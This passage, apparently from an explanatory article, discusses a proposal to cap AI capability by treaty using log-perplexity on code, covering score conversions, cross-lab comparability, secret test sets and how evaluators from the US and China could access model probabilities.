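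He reports the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the model behind the recent mathematical results about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of code was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and the mathematics model's to a choice among 2.1. The range where he expects further abilities corresponds to about 2.0, so a treaty limit would have to distinguish between models with very similar scores.

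Pachocki admits that companies use different test data and that perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reasoning at length, so a developer could stay under a perplexity limit and still improve its model a great deal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not set a first limit or a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Two states could agree on a common set of test texts, but they would have to keep it secret from developers, who could otherwise train on it.

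Evaluators would also need access to the models, because they can calculate perplexity only from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can get these probabilities, so American evaluators could measure many Chinese models without the developers' cooperation. Chinese evaluators would need cooperation from OpenAI or Anthropic to measure those companies' models, and evaluators from either country would need the developer's help to measure an unreleased model.
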